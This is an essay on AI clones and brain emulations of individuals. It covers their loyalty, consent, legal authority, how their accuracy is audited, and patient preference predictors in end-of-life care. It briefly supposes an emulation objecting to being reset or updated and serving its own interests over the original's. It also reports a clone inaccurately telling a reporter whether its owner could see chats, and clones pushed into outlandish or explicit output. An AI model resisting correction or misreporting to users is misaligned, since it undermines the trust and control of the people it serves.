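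Wishes about oneself also make fidelity harder to measure. If Ruth's accountant asks Ruth and her emulation "Do you want to keep the house?", both say yes, but Ruth means that she should have it and the emulation means that it should. A scorer would count these conflicting answers as a match. To avoid this, the accountant would have to ask the emulation what Ruth wants. The problem doesn't normally arise with an AI clone, because its builder has told it to answer as Ruth, so "my house" means hers.

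### Whether an emulation would stay loyal

Before the scan, Ruth might try to prevent the quarrel by deciding that she will keep the house and the emulation will do her tax returns. This may fail. In a footnote to *Personal Identity*, Parfit argues that a man about to divide can't resolve a conflict between duty and desire by intending that one of the resulting people will do his duty while the other does as he likes, because the one with the duty will wake up with the same conflict. Ruth's emulation would likewise dislike tax returns as much as she does.

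An emulation of Ruth would inherit her concern for herself but direct it at itself, so it would not be devoted to Ruth in the way people may expect. Parfit's distinction between two kinds of concern about one's own future helps to show where it might be loyal to her. Direct concern includes the dread of one's own pain and death, while derivative concern comes from caring about other things, such as wanting to stay active to finish a project or protect someone. The emulation would share Ruth's love for her brother, so it would probably help her get him out of debt, but it would have no special dread of her pain.

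We can therefore predict the emulation's loyalty better from how Ruth at 40 would treat a twin sister than from how she treats herself. If she is generous to her family, the emulation will probably be generous to her at first. That could change if she keeps the house and salary while it works without pay.

Regular resets would stop new resentments from building up, but they wouldn't remove the conflict over the house, because the wish to keep it is already in the saved state. Shulman's groups of copies would start from someone whose loyalty had been tested, but a person who would give up her house for the good of the group may be rare.

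The emulation's loyalty might also change if its beliefs about identity change. Parfit hoped that people who accepted his view would become less selfish, because they would see less of a gap between themselves and others. But he ended his 1971 paper by asking whether they would also feel less love and loyalty toward particular people.

### When similar reasoning supports cooperation

Even a selfish emulation might cooperate with Ruth because it thinks as she does. Suppose each has papers that would save the other $3,000 in tax, and that finding and sending them takes $1,000 worth of work. They can't talk beforehand and will have no dealings afterwards. Just after the scan, Ruth could reason that the emulation will probably decide as she does. Each gains $2,000 if both send the papers and nothing if both refuse, so she should send them.

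Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because Ruth's choice is good evidence of the emulation's. Causal decision theorists reject it because her choice has no effect on the emulation's, so whatever it does, she will be $1,000 better off if she refuses. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, holds in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that refusing to cooperate is rational however alike the two people are.

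On the evidential view, it is possible to calculate how much divergence the argument can survive. Let b be the benefit each receives from the other's papers and c the cost of sending its own. Ruth should send hers if

b × [P(it sends | she sends) − P(it sends | she refuses)] > c

The expression in square brackets is how much more likely the emulation is to send its papers if Ruth sends hers. Here it has to be more than one third.

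| How the emulation's choice relates to Ruth's | Difference in probability | If she sends, she can expect | If she refuses, she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1.00 | $2,000 | $0 |
| The same 82% of the time, whatever she does | 0.64 | $1,460 | $540 |
| The same 60% of the time, whatever she does | 0.20 | $800 | $1,200 |
| It sends 90% of the time, whatever she does | 0 | $1,700 | $2,700 |

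The last row shows that agreement isn't enough unless it comes from reasoning Ruth and the emulation still share, rather than from a habit both happen to have. If Ruth also sends her papers 90% of the time, but for her own reasons, the two will make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), as often as in the second row. But her choice is then no evidence of the emulation's, so by the evidential argument she should refuse.

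Ten years of separate life also weaken the argument because the two will seldom face the same decision. Ruth may own the house while the emulation worries about paying for its computer, so they could reach different conclusions even if they reasoned identically. By then they would do better to rely on affection, contracts and the prospect of future dealings, which don't require them to think alike.

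### What the copy could claim for itself

Parfit also asks whether a replica would inherit the original's guilt. Suppose Parfit committed a crime before the scan, and the police catch his replica, Backup. The judge gives Backup a life sentence because Backup has all the normal psychological connections to Parfit. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something Parfit did before he existed. Parfit expects most of us to agree with Backup. But he thinks ordinary identity consists of little more than those connections, so if they can't make Backup guilty, perhaps nobody ever deserves punishment.

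On Lewis's theory, however, Backup did exist at the time of the crime, because he and Parfit shared the stages in which it took place.

The same reasoning applies to property. An emulation that remembers working for fifteen years to pay the mortgage will feel that it has earned the house. If it uses Backup's defence to avoid Ruth's debts, it can't easily claim her assets. If both count as having done the work, a fair settlement would resemble a divorce more than a software purchase. Either way, neither has such a claim on what the other earned after the scan.

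The emulation's strongest claims would come from its own experiences. If it can suffer, its pain matters morally whether or not it is Ruth. Resetting it an hour after the scan would erase an hour of memories, while resetting it after ten years would erase most of what it had become. Frequent early resets are therefore easier to defend than a late one, and the emulation has a reason to object to an update that would make it more faithful to Ruth.

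This assumes that an emulation would be conscious. Wiley and Koene favour the functional view that a system has a mind if it does what a brain does. The philosopher John Searle denied that simulating a brain is enough to produce a mind, pointing out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. If he is right, the emulation would protest at the reset but experience nothing.

It is even more doubtful that an AI clone could be conscious. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, David Chalmers (2023) thought it somewhat unlikely that the models of that time were conscious, but he took the possibility seriously for their successors. A clone's statements about itself are poor evidence. If Ruth's clone says that it is afraid of being switched off, that may only be because Ruth would be afraid. Evidence would have to come from how the underlying model works. Even if that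 model had interests, they might have nothing to do with Ruth's, since it can play thousands of other people.

### Speaking for someone without being them

Ruth's solicitor can act for her without being her, and her brother could probably say whether she would sell the piano. Being the same person also doesn't make someone a good representative, since Ruth at 50 may misremember the opinions she held at 40 or argue against them. So the accountant can consult a copy without first deciding whether Parfit or Olson is right about personal identity.

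He does have to ask whether the emulation knows what Ruth wants and would put her wishes ahead of its own. On the first day, it understands better than anyone else could how much she wants the house, but he shouldn't let it decide who gets the house, because it wants the house just as much. An AI clone without wishes of its own wouldn't have this conflict, but it would be more likely to be wrong about what Ruth wants.

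## Can a copy answer for an original who can still be asked?

Ruth's accountant can consult a copy of her, but he can also call her while she is alive and well. People who make AI clones of themselves often do so because they are too busy to take every call.

### What clones of living people are allowed to do

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built a clone from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages. He first used it to draft text, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. They can talk to it before they "bring something to me", he says in The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026). So staff can get the clone's advice and still go to Allaire. But if an employee drops a good idea because the clone advised against it, Allaire will never hear of the idea and can't correct the mistake.

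Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, refers some people who want his advice to his AI clone, Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail advisory firm, charges $30 a month for access to his clone, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The head of Delphi, the company whose tool Rachitsky used, compares such clones to books. The comparison describes their authority fairly, because following a clone's advice, like following a book's, doesn't create an agreement with the person behind it.

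Other executives ask less of their clones. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that staff at Uber rehearse presentations in front of "Dara AI" before giving them to the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank had a clone deliver his prepared remarks on an earnings call. Klarna's marketing chief says in Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* that he made one for employees with complaints because he "just didn't want to hear the whining", and a clone used for that hardly needs to resemble him.

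Job applicants can now send clones too. On TwinCafe, a platform launched by Ashutosh Garg of the recruitment company Eightfold AI, applicants upload a résumé and work samples to create a clone that recruiters can question. Recruiters would keep the real interview for matters that need human judgment. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) reports Garg's hope that clones will "fill in the blanks" about things like career breaks. But a clone is most likely to invent an answer where its records have gaps, and the applicant would have to explain that answer later.

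Fenwick and Jurcys also mention clones that negotiate for a human "principal", though they give no example. The nearest thing to a clone that votes was AI Steve, based on the businessman Steve Endacott, who stood in Britain's 2024 general election and lost. The plan was for AI Steve to turn constituents' proposals into policies and for Endacott to hold the seat and vote. An article in The Conversation lists Endacott, the developers and even the voters among those who might have been held responsible for AI Steve's errors.

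### Clones that said things their originals rejected

Caryn Marjorie, an influencer, launched CarynAI in 2023 as an AI "girlfriend" that customers could hire for $1 a minute. She soon said it had gone "rogue" and was producing sexually explicit content against its programming, according to Newshub's *Caryn Marjorie says her 'AI girlfriend' digital twin has gone rogue* (2023). She later sold the rights to another company, which made a friendlier version. Users were still sexually aggressive towards it, and Marjorie told The Conversation that its replies disturbed her more than the users' messages. The first company kept its own version running.

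Min (2025) reports in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot* that Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, launched AI Mark in August 2025 so that constituents could reach him at any hour. After a PoliticsHome reporter got some outlandish remarks out of the chatbot, Sewards said he would "tighten" it.

Both clones went wrong early, under pressure from users who wanted to see what they would say. Neither had started out accurate and then become outdated. An outdated opinion would be harder to catch, because it would sound like the original and the original would once have held it.

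Asking the clone whether it disagrees with the original doesn't help. When a reporter asked AI Mark whether it ever disagreed with the real Sewards, it replied that it had no "personal feelings or disagreements" and that its role was to represent his views, according to The Nightly (2025). It also didn't say when Britain would recognise a Palestinian state, although the prime minister had recently announced a conditional plan to do so in September. The omission could have been a deliberate limit or a gap in its information, and a constituent couldn't have told which.

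### Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose a music school wants to borrow the piano that belonged to Ruth's mother, and Ruth's clone says Ruth would agree. Even if the clone is right, the school would be taking the piano without permission if it acted on that answer alone. Ruth's consent would give the school a right to borrow the piano, which an accurate prediction of her consent can't do. If asked, she might also set conditions, such as insurance.

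Asking can also change the answer. When the school calls, Ruth may look at the piano properly for the first time in years and decide to take lessons. The clone would then be wrong about her, though it was right that morning. A better clone might predict what she would conclude after thinking about it. But if Giubilini and colleagues are right that people form some of their values by choosing, there may be nothing to predict until she has to choose.

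Voting has the same problem. If a clone voted exactly as Ruth would vote today, she wouldn't need to learn about the candidates, and learning about them might have changed her vote. Fenwick and Jurcys cite a related worry, that people who leave such things to technology may lose some of their practical wisdom.

People act on guesses about what others would allow. Ruth's brother can take a biscuit from her kitchen without asking because he expects she won't mind. If he is wrong, she can tell him and he can buy more. Ruth's clone could choose between two dates for Ruth's haircut on the same basis.

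For larger decisions, Ruth can authorise the clone in advance. Her consent then comes from that authorisation, so its terms matter more than how accurately the clone predicts her answers. If she has told the clone to accept any lunch invitation, she has agreed to some lunches she won't enjoy. But nobody has permission to take the piano if she has said nothing about it, even if the clone correctly guesses that she would agree.

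### Conditions for using a clone

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed five conditions for a permissible duplicate, which Fenwick and Jurcys list as consent, minimal positive value, transparency, harm mitigation and contextual integrity.

Danaher and Nyholm want the original to know who is making the duplicate and why, and to be able to try it before anyone else does. The original must also be able to withdraw consent at any time and must give it again for a new use. The duplicate needs to have only a little positive value. It is enough that someone enjoys talking to his own duplicate at night, but a fraudster's profit doesn't count. Transparency means that other people know they are dealing with a duplicate.

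Danaher and Nyholm suspect that harm mitigation is the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. The older CarynAI, for example, was still running after Marjorie had moved to another company.

The last condition rules out duplicates where the real person ought to be present, such as in a talk with their spouse after work. People may disagree about which situations those are. The Star reports that Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them his clone for meetings and found that "they actually want to meet me".

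Danaher and Nyholm claim only that a duplicate is permissible if it meets all five conditions. A duplicate might be acceptable without meeting all of them, and a permissible duplicate might still be a bad idea.

Their rule about renewing consent covers changes to the clone or its use, but a frozen clone stays the same while the original changes. Ruth's clone might do the same job in the same way for ten years while she leaves the church. Its outdated answers would misrepresent her, so the condition on harm would apply, but only once somebody noticed. Asking for her consent again at fixed intervals, whether or not the clone has changed, would be safer.

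The ethicist Matthias Braun pays more attention to keeping the copy accurate. He writes about medicine, where doctors might test an operation on a simulation of a patient's heart. He argues that the simulation must match the patient closely enough for the decision at hand, which requires regular updates, and that the patient and the doctor must be able to find out what data and assumptions it uses. The patient must also be able to choose where the simulation represents her and to change or end the arrangement. Braun thinks that without this control, representation can turn into illegitimate prediction or surveillance.

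It is harder to confirm that a copy matches the original for opinions than for hearts. A doctor can compare a simulated heart with a new scan, but checking a clone's account of Ruth's opinions requires asking her.

*Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging each use of a copy separately. It sets out a two-tier framework, based on harm and proportionality, from an international group of experts who met in Singapore in September 2025. The framework rests on four values, whose weight can differ between, say, medicine and entertainment: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. *Beyond Deepfakes* calls this an international ethical consensus, but its 22 authors include Nyholm and Jurcys, so its similarity to their earlier proposals isn't independent confirmation. Proportionality seems a sensible test for old clones,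 since a ten-year-old clone of Ruth might be good enough to recommend a film but not to advise her bank.

Fenwick and Jurcys also want enforceable rights, including a right to have one's clone deleted. That right would matter to people who change jobs. The Straits Times reports that a company called Sensay plans to make clones of departing employees to stay on as consultants of a sort. An employee would go on learning elsewhere while her old firm kept asking the clone for her views.

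### Human agents who know us less well

Ruth's solicitor would probably do worse than her clone on a survey about her opinions, yet Ruth lets him act for her. It may therefore seem inconsistent to distrust the clone.

But Ruth didn't choose her solicitor for his ability to predict her. She tells him what she wants, and he rings her when something unexpected comes up. He owes her loyalty, and she can sue him if he is careless. Armstrong, in *Should you build an AI clone of your CEO?*, objects that Meta's planned clone of Mark Zuckerberg hands judgment to a system that nobody can hold responsible for what it says. A clone's mistakes could also spread further. A solicitor who misunderstands Ruth may mishandle one letter, while a clone with as many conversations as Lennybot could repeat the same mistake dozens of times in a morning.

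A good agent also keeps secrets, but a clone that accurately reproduces the original's reasoning can reveal how to persuade them. Sarah Baldeo, a neuroscientist who travels for work, made a clone from her text messages and household rules so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice. According to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), he asked it how to persuade her to let him visit a Chicago coffee house. It told him that she values new experiences and helped him frame the request, which succeeded. "I was manipulated by my own reasoning," Baldeo said, though she thought his use of the clone was clever.

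The problem would be more serious in a sale. Suppose Ruth is asking $5,000 for her car but would accept $4,000. If a buyer asks her clone what she would settle for, the most faithful answer is $4,000, which costs her up to $1,000. A human agent who knew her lowest price would not reveal it. A negotiating clone therefore needs instructions about what to conceal, and it may need to keep its prediction of what Ruth would accept separate from what it tells the buyer.

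The objection still has some force. Ruth's clone may well answer her routine letters better than a new assistant would if she gives it clear instructions, makes a named person responsible for it and has it ring her when it is unsure.

### Who has to honour the clone's answer

In common-law countries, an agent acting for Ruth can commit her to a deal in two main ways. He has actual authority if she told him to make the deal, and apparent authority if she led others to reasonably believe that he could make it. Apparent authority can commit her even to a deal she had privately forbidden.

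A computer program isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense. Courts tend to treat it as a tool of whoever uses it, which usually leaves that person responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after he travelled, though the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars.

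The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information from a company, not a contract made by someone's clone. Still, it suggests that anyone who offers a clone to the public will find it hard to disown the clone's answers. If a stranger made the clone without the person's knowledge, she is in a much better position, because she never invited anyone to rely on it.

Changing her mind may not release Ruth from the clone's commitments either. Suppose she put the clone on her website at 40 and announced that it could accept invitations to speak. When she is 50, it accepts one from a parish group, which books a hall. The group had no reason to know that she had left the church, so it has a fair claim against her. To avoid this, Ruth would have to switch the clone off or tell people that it no longer speaks for her.

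### Checking the clone with 50 questions

Suppose Ruth's clone has answered several thousand questions this year. Someone picks 50 of them at random, and Ruth answers them without seeing what the clone said. Their answers match on 43, or 86%.

Another 50 questions would have given a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way of allowing for this, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

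where p is the share of matches (0.86), n is the number of questions (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It runs from about 74% to 93%.

The auditor should compare this with Ruth's own test-retest consistency, so she answers the same 50 questions again two weeks later.

| Ruth repeats her own answer on | 86% divided by that rate | What the check suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.08 | The clone predicts her about as well as her own earlier answers do |
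| 90% | 0.96 | The clone may be slightly worse, but 50 questions can't show it |
| 98% | 0.88 | The clone is probably worse, since 98% is above the interval |

Her own rate is also an estimate, so a borderline result calls for more questions.

The auditor also needs an earlier check to tell whether the clone and Ruth have grown apart. Suppose the clone matched Ruth on 46 of 50 questions in its first month and on 43 in a later check. That fall could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 420 questions in each check to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 92% to 86%, and most people wouldn't agree to answer that many. With 50 questions, agreement would have to fall to about 70% for the auditor to have the same chance of detecting it.

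The seven mismatches may be more informative than the total. Suppose 40 of the questions were routine and the clone got 39 right, while the other 10 were about money and it got only four right. The interval for four out of ten runs from 17% to 69%. That is wide, but even 69% is too low for a clone that handles Ruth's money. The next check should include more questions about money than a random draw would.

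For each mismatch, the auditor can also look up what Ruth and the clone said at the start. If Ruth's old answer matches the clone's current one, she has probably changed. If the clone's old answer differs from the one it gives now, the software may have changed.

An audit of a clone like Allaire's also needs to check conversations after which an employee dropped an idea. Otherwise it could miss mistakes that never reached Allaire.

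Checking a copy means somebody reads other people's conversations with it, so those people should know this before they start. Sewards's office receives recordings of calls to AI Mark, according to PoliticsHome. In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), a reporter asked the clone of Delphi's chief executive whether the executive had access to their chat, and it said no. The reporter found the clone helpful but not entirely accurate, so a written notice from the owner would be a better source on that question.

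### Expiry dates, limits by subject and referral

Ruth's authorisation should expire sooner on subjects where her views change faster. Suppose she wants the copy to match her on at least 80% of yes-or-no questions. It now matches her on 86%, and its answers don't change. If she changes her views on a subject at a steady rate and keeps 90% of them over ten years, agreement will fall to 80% in about eight years. If she keeps only 90% over two years, agreement will fall to 80% in about 20 months.

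These dates are less exact than they look. The true figure today could be 74%, which is already too low, so the check is worth repeating well before the expiry date. A bereavement or a new job should also move the date earlier. When the date arrives, the clone should stop answering on that subject, because people who want an answer may ignore a warning that it is out of date.

Limits by subject also have a drawback, as Sewards explains in his account for PoliticsHome. AI Mark needed loose limits to have useful conversations, but loosening them even slightly made it more likely to write dating profiles for anyone who asked. After thousands of conversations, he restricted it to key phrases, which made it hard to distinguish from an ordinary chatbot. Ruth's clone could have looser limits because it would deal mainly with people she knows, who are less likely to spend hours trying to break it.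 She could let it arrange appointments and draft letters, but not borrow or give away money.

When a question falls outside the limits, the clone should refer it to the original. AI Mark takes a message if a constituent's case is complicated, and Sewards describes it as a better voicemail service. Within the limits, the clone should still refer a question when

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

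Suppose a call takes $20 worth of Ruth's time. If the clone is wrong on 14% of questions, it should call her about any question on which a mistake would cost more than about $143. For questions about money, where it was wrong six times out of ten, the threshold falls to about $33.

The average error rate can mislead if the question is unusual. A clone may sound sure of an answer that was right ten years ago but is wrong now, so its confidence is weak evidence. There is better reason to ask Ruth if the records contain nothing on the subject or if saved versions of the clone disagree. Some questions should go to her even if the clone is almost certainly right, because they need her consent. The loan for the holiday flat is one example, and when her accountant rings her about it, he can also ask whether she has read the agreement.

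## Can a copy answer for an original who has died or lost the capacity to decide?

Ruth's accountant can ring her when a question falls outside her clone's limits. If she has died or had a severe stroke, nobody can correct the clone or tell him that she has changed her mind. The permission she gave the clone may also have lapsed, because in common-law countries an agent's ordinary authority ends when the person they act for dies or loses the capacity to decide. But if she is alive and on a ventilator, someone still has to decide whether doctors should keep her on it.

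### Deciding as the patient would have decided

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a proxy, such as a spouse, a brother or someone the patient chose. In many countries the proxy has to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have, not as the proxy thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this rule into a question and a moral claim. A copy can help only with the question, which is what the patient would choose if she were in her present situation but still able to decide. The moral claim is that the proxy ought to make that choice.

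David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' treatment choices in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In such studies, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to patients and ask which treatments they would want, then ask the proxies to predict the answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had already talked about the patient's wishes.

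Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, call proxies only slightly better than chance, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls them no better than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. A tougher comparison is with always giving the most common answer. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, predicting refusal for everyone would be right 70% of the time, so a brother who was right 68% of the time would have no advantage from knowing his sister.

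### How stable treatment wishes are

Ruth's brother could know exactly what she wanted last year and still be wrong about what she would want now. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked people about their end-of-life care more than once. Only 24 had enough data to calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same, and in 17 of those it was over 70%. Seriously ill people generally had more stable wishes than older adults without a serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. Nine studies checked whether wishes changed when people's health did, and found no consistent pattern.

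*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* concludes from a review by Auriemma and colleagues that about 30% of patients change their minds unpredictably. But Auriemma and colleagues chose not to calculate an average because the studies used such different methods and intervals.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, which covers 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher with each extra round of questions. Murali and colleagues infer that patients' wishes are highly changeable and that researchers who ask only twice miss many of the changes.

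However, they counted a patient as having changed if any of her answers differed, so each extra round gave her another chance to misreport her view. If a patient never changes her mind but misreports her view one time in ten, as Ruth did in the earlier example, the chance that her answers differ rises from 18% over two rounds to 52% over seven, the most rounds in any of the studies. That is also an increase of about seven points per round, so misreporting could produce the same pattern.

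It probably isn't the whole explanation. In one study, patients who felt hopeless tended to shift from wanting a longer life to wanting a better one. In another, patients who had recently been in hospital became more likely to want to die at home. These changes have understandable causes, though a change that comes from hopelessness may not last once the hopelessness lifts.

People who have written down their wishes report much steadier views. An advance directive is a document stating which treatments a person would want or refuse if she could no longer decide. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues followed 5,726 people with directives in the Netherlands for six years (*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, 2018). Every year and a half, they asked those who had been through an illness, a bereavement or another major event whether it had changed their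 views. About 97 to 98% said their views were the same or stronger.

But van Wijmen and colleagues didn't compare people's answers over time, and someone who has forgotten her old view may sincerely report that it hasn't changed. Between 6% and 10% of members of a right-to-die association had altered a directive or written a new one in the same periods, while fewer than 2% said their preferences had changed. Some of the alterations may only have been clarifications.

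*Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) found that, among 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, 86% kept the same preferences after 18 months (95% interval about 77% to 92%). In the United States, *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 700 of 5,646 older adults, or 12%, changed their minds within eight years about whether to limit treatment in a living will.

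A copy should therefore at least match the 68% accuracy that relatives achieve. If Ruth wrote down her answer to the same question 18 months ago, the standard is closer to 86%, and doctors should read her answer before they consult any copy.

### A predictor trained on one patient's records

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do may not cover the illness they later get. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces to 2007. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and work out how the answers vary with age, gender, religion and other characteristics. A computer could then use the answers of similar people to predict what an unconscious patient would want.

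Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a typical member of her group, regardless of her own reasons and values. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), an AI clone for medical decisions. They would fine-tune a language model on a patient's emails, posts, health records and transcribed conversations with doctors. If she was willing, they would add her answers to questions about imaginary illnesses, or her choices in games that make her trade one benefit for another. They could give the medical material more influence than her shopping history by training the model on it more often.

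The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would choose and how sure she would be. It would also predict how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have.

Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if most young women would refuse it, a P4 might predict that S would want it. But today's clones tend to do worst with people whose preferences are unusual. The clones that Peng and colleagues tested stayed too close to the average, so a P4 might give S's family the answer most young women would give, in words that sound like hers.

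Some critics argue that even a correct prediction wouldn't respect the patient's autonomy, because a machine can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't ask this of people. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him last week, nobody complains that he doesn't know why she said it. This reply is good when the proxy is passing on the patient's own words, but weaker when a model has to extend them to a new case. Suppose Ruth once refused ventilation because her mother had spent months on a ventilator. Someone who knows the reason can see that it may not apply to three days of ventilation after an operation.

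The philosopher Jakob Mainz points out that patients also have preferences about how others work out their wishes. Ruth might not want anyone to decide about her ventilator from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse a P4 or exclude some of their records. They suggest several options for a patient who never considered the matter, from asking relatives for consent to not using a P4 at all, but don't choose one.

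The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states a further objection. It is most convincing at the extremes. If Ruth told an interviewer that she would never accept a feeding tube, doctors can read the transcript. If nothing she said or wrote bears on the question, the model can only guess. But many cases lie in between. For about four in ten survey questions in Park and colleagues' study, the interviews did not contain the answer but gave some basis for inferring it. A P4 might help in such cases if it showed doctors the passages it based its prediction on. Without them, doctors may not notice that it is guessing because, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, language models can sound just as confident when they have little evidence.

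The most promising P4 may be one that the patient uses while she is well. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) discuss a suggestion by two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct. Once she approves the directive, it records her own decision rather than a prediction. Her corrections would also show how accurately the P4 predicted her preferences, which nobody can check after she has died or lost capacity.

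### Testing predictions on people who can still answer

No published test shows that a P4 can predict what incapacitated patients would have wanted. Earp and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper why this would be hard to show. The patient can't confirm the prediction, and she may die. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Researchers therefore have to test predictors mainly on people who can still answer.

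The closest published test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on health and ageing. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on information that health records usually contain, and a third on more personal information about people's preferences. The models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did.

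This was not a test of a full P4, because the models weren't language models fine-tuned on one person's writings. It also covered only one decision, and a score of 70.6% might mean little if most participants gave the same answer. Still, the result impressed Earp and colleagues, partly because two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier called hopes for a near-term P4 overly optimistic.

GPT-4 achieved almost the same accuracy in a different task. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that it predicted 70.5% of choices correctly. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples of a patient's choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, appears to be an earlier report of the same research. It describes 50 synthetic patients based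 on real choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions that offered two treatments with different costs, side effects and chances of survival.

These artificial patients were a poor test of individuality. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the patients in the earlier results had similar preferences, and that it remained unclear whether language models could predict individual choices when preferences differ. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might learn more from the same examples.

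Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reports plans for a test with data from real patients at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. The researcher, Ahmad, hopes eventually to develop models that are right about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are now. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right. This could make a model that always recommends treatment look better than it is, because patients who are glad to be alive will probably approve of the treatment that saved them, and those who would have refused it may have died before they could say so.

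All these scores would fall over time. Suppose copies give the same answers as 70.6% of patients on the day they are made, and 86% of patients would give the same answer 18 months later. If the copies' mistakes are unrelated to the patients' changes of mind, the copies will then match about 65% of patients. That is slightly worse than relatives do, and relatives can also notice some of the changes.

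### The contented patient with dementia

Substituted judgment gives authority to the patient's past wishes. This is hardest to accept when she is awake, happy and seems to want something else.

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she painted much the same picture again and again. He thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

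Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the document. He distinguishes people's experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding pain, from their critical interests, which depend on their convictions about what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form convictions about her life. Her earlier convictions still apply to it, just as breaking a promise can harm someone who has forgotten it. Dworkin also argues that we respect autonomy because it lets people shape their lives according to their own characters. Margo can no longer do this, so her last competent decision stands.

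The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes, since many take each day as it comes. People who sign such documents may also know little about dementia and wrongly expect it to be miserable. A competent patient who refuses antibiotics can listen to her doctor and reconsider, but Margo can't. Dresser would therefore have the doctors decide based on what is good for Margo now, and treat her.

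In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions whether patients with Alzheimer's have only pleasures and pains left. On her account, people value something if they think it is good and would consider it a mistake to stop caring about it. They can do this without remembering their whole lives. Some patients can still value things even if they can't work out how to act on their values. She argues that carers should respect those values and help patients act on them.

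Suppose Ruth has a copy of herself made when she is 60 and healthy. At 75 she has dementia. She no longer knows her brother's name, but she smiles when he visits, and every afternoon she plays the same three hymns for the other residents of her care home. When she catches pneumonia, the copy says that Ruth would refuse antibiotics.

If Dworkin is right, it matters how the clone arrived at this answer. If Ruth told the interviewer, after careful thought, that she would refuse antibiotics in this situation, her brother should rely on the recording, and the clone has only helped him find it. If the clone inferred the refusal from her fondness for independence, she never made a decision for him to honour. The inference would still be some evidence of her critical interests, but much weaker than a recorded statement.

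Dworkin's view also favours the later clone over the one from when she was 40, because Ruth gave up some of her old convictions while she was still competent. Once she loses the capacity to form new convictions, the ones that matter to Dworkin stop changing. A clone that was accurate up to that point would stay accurate.

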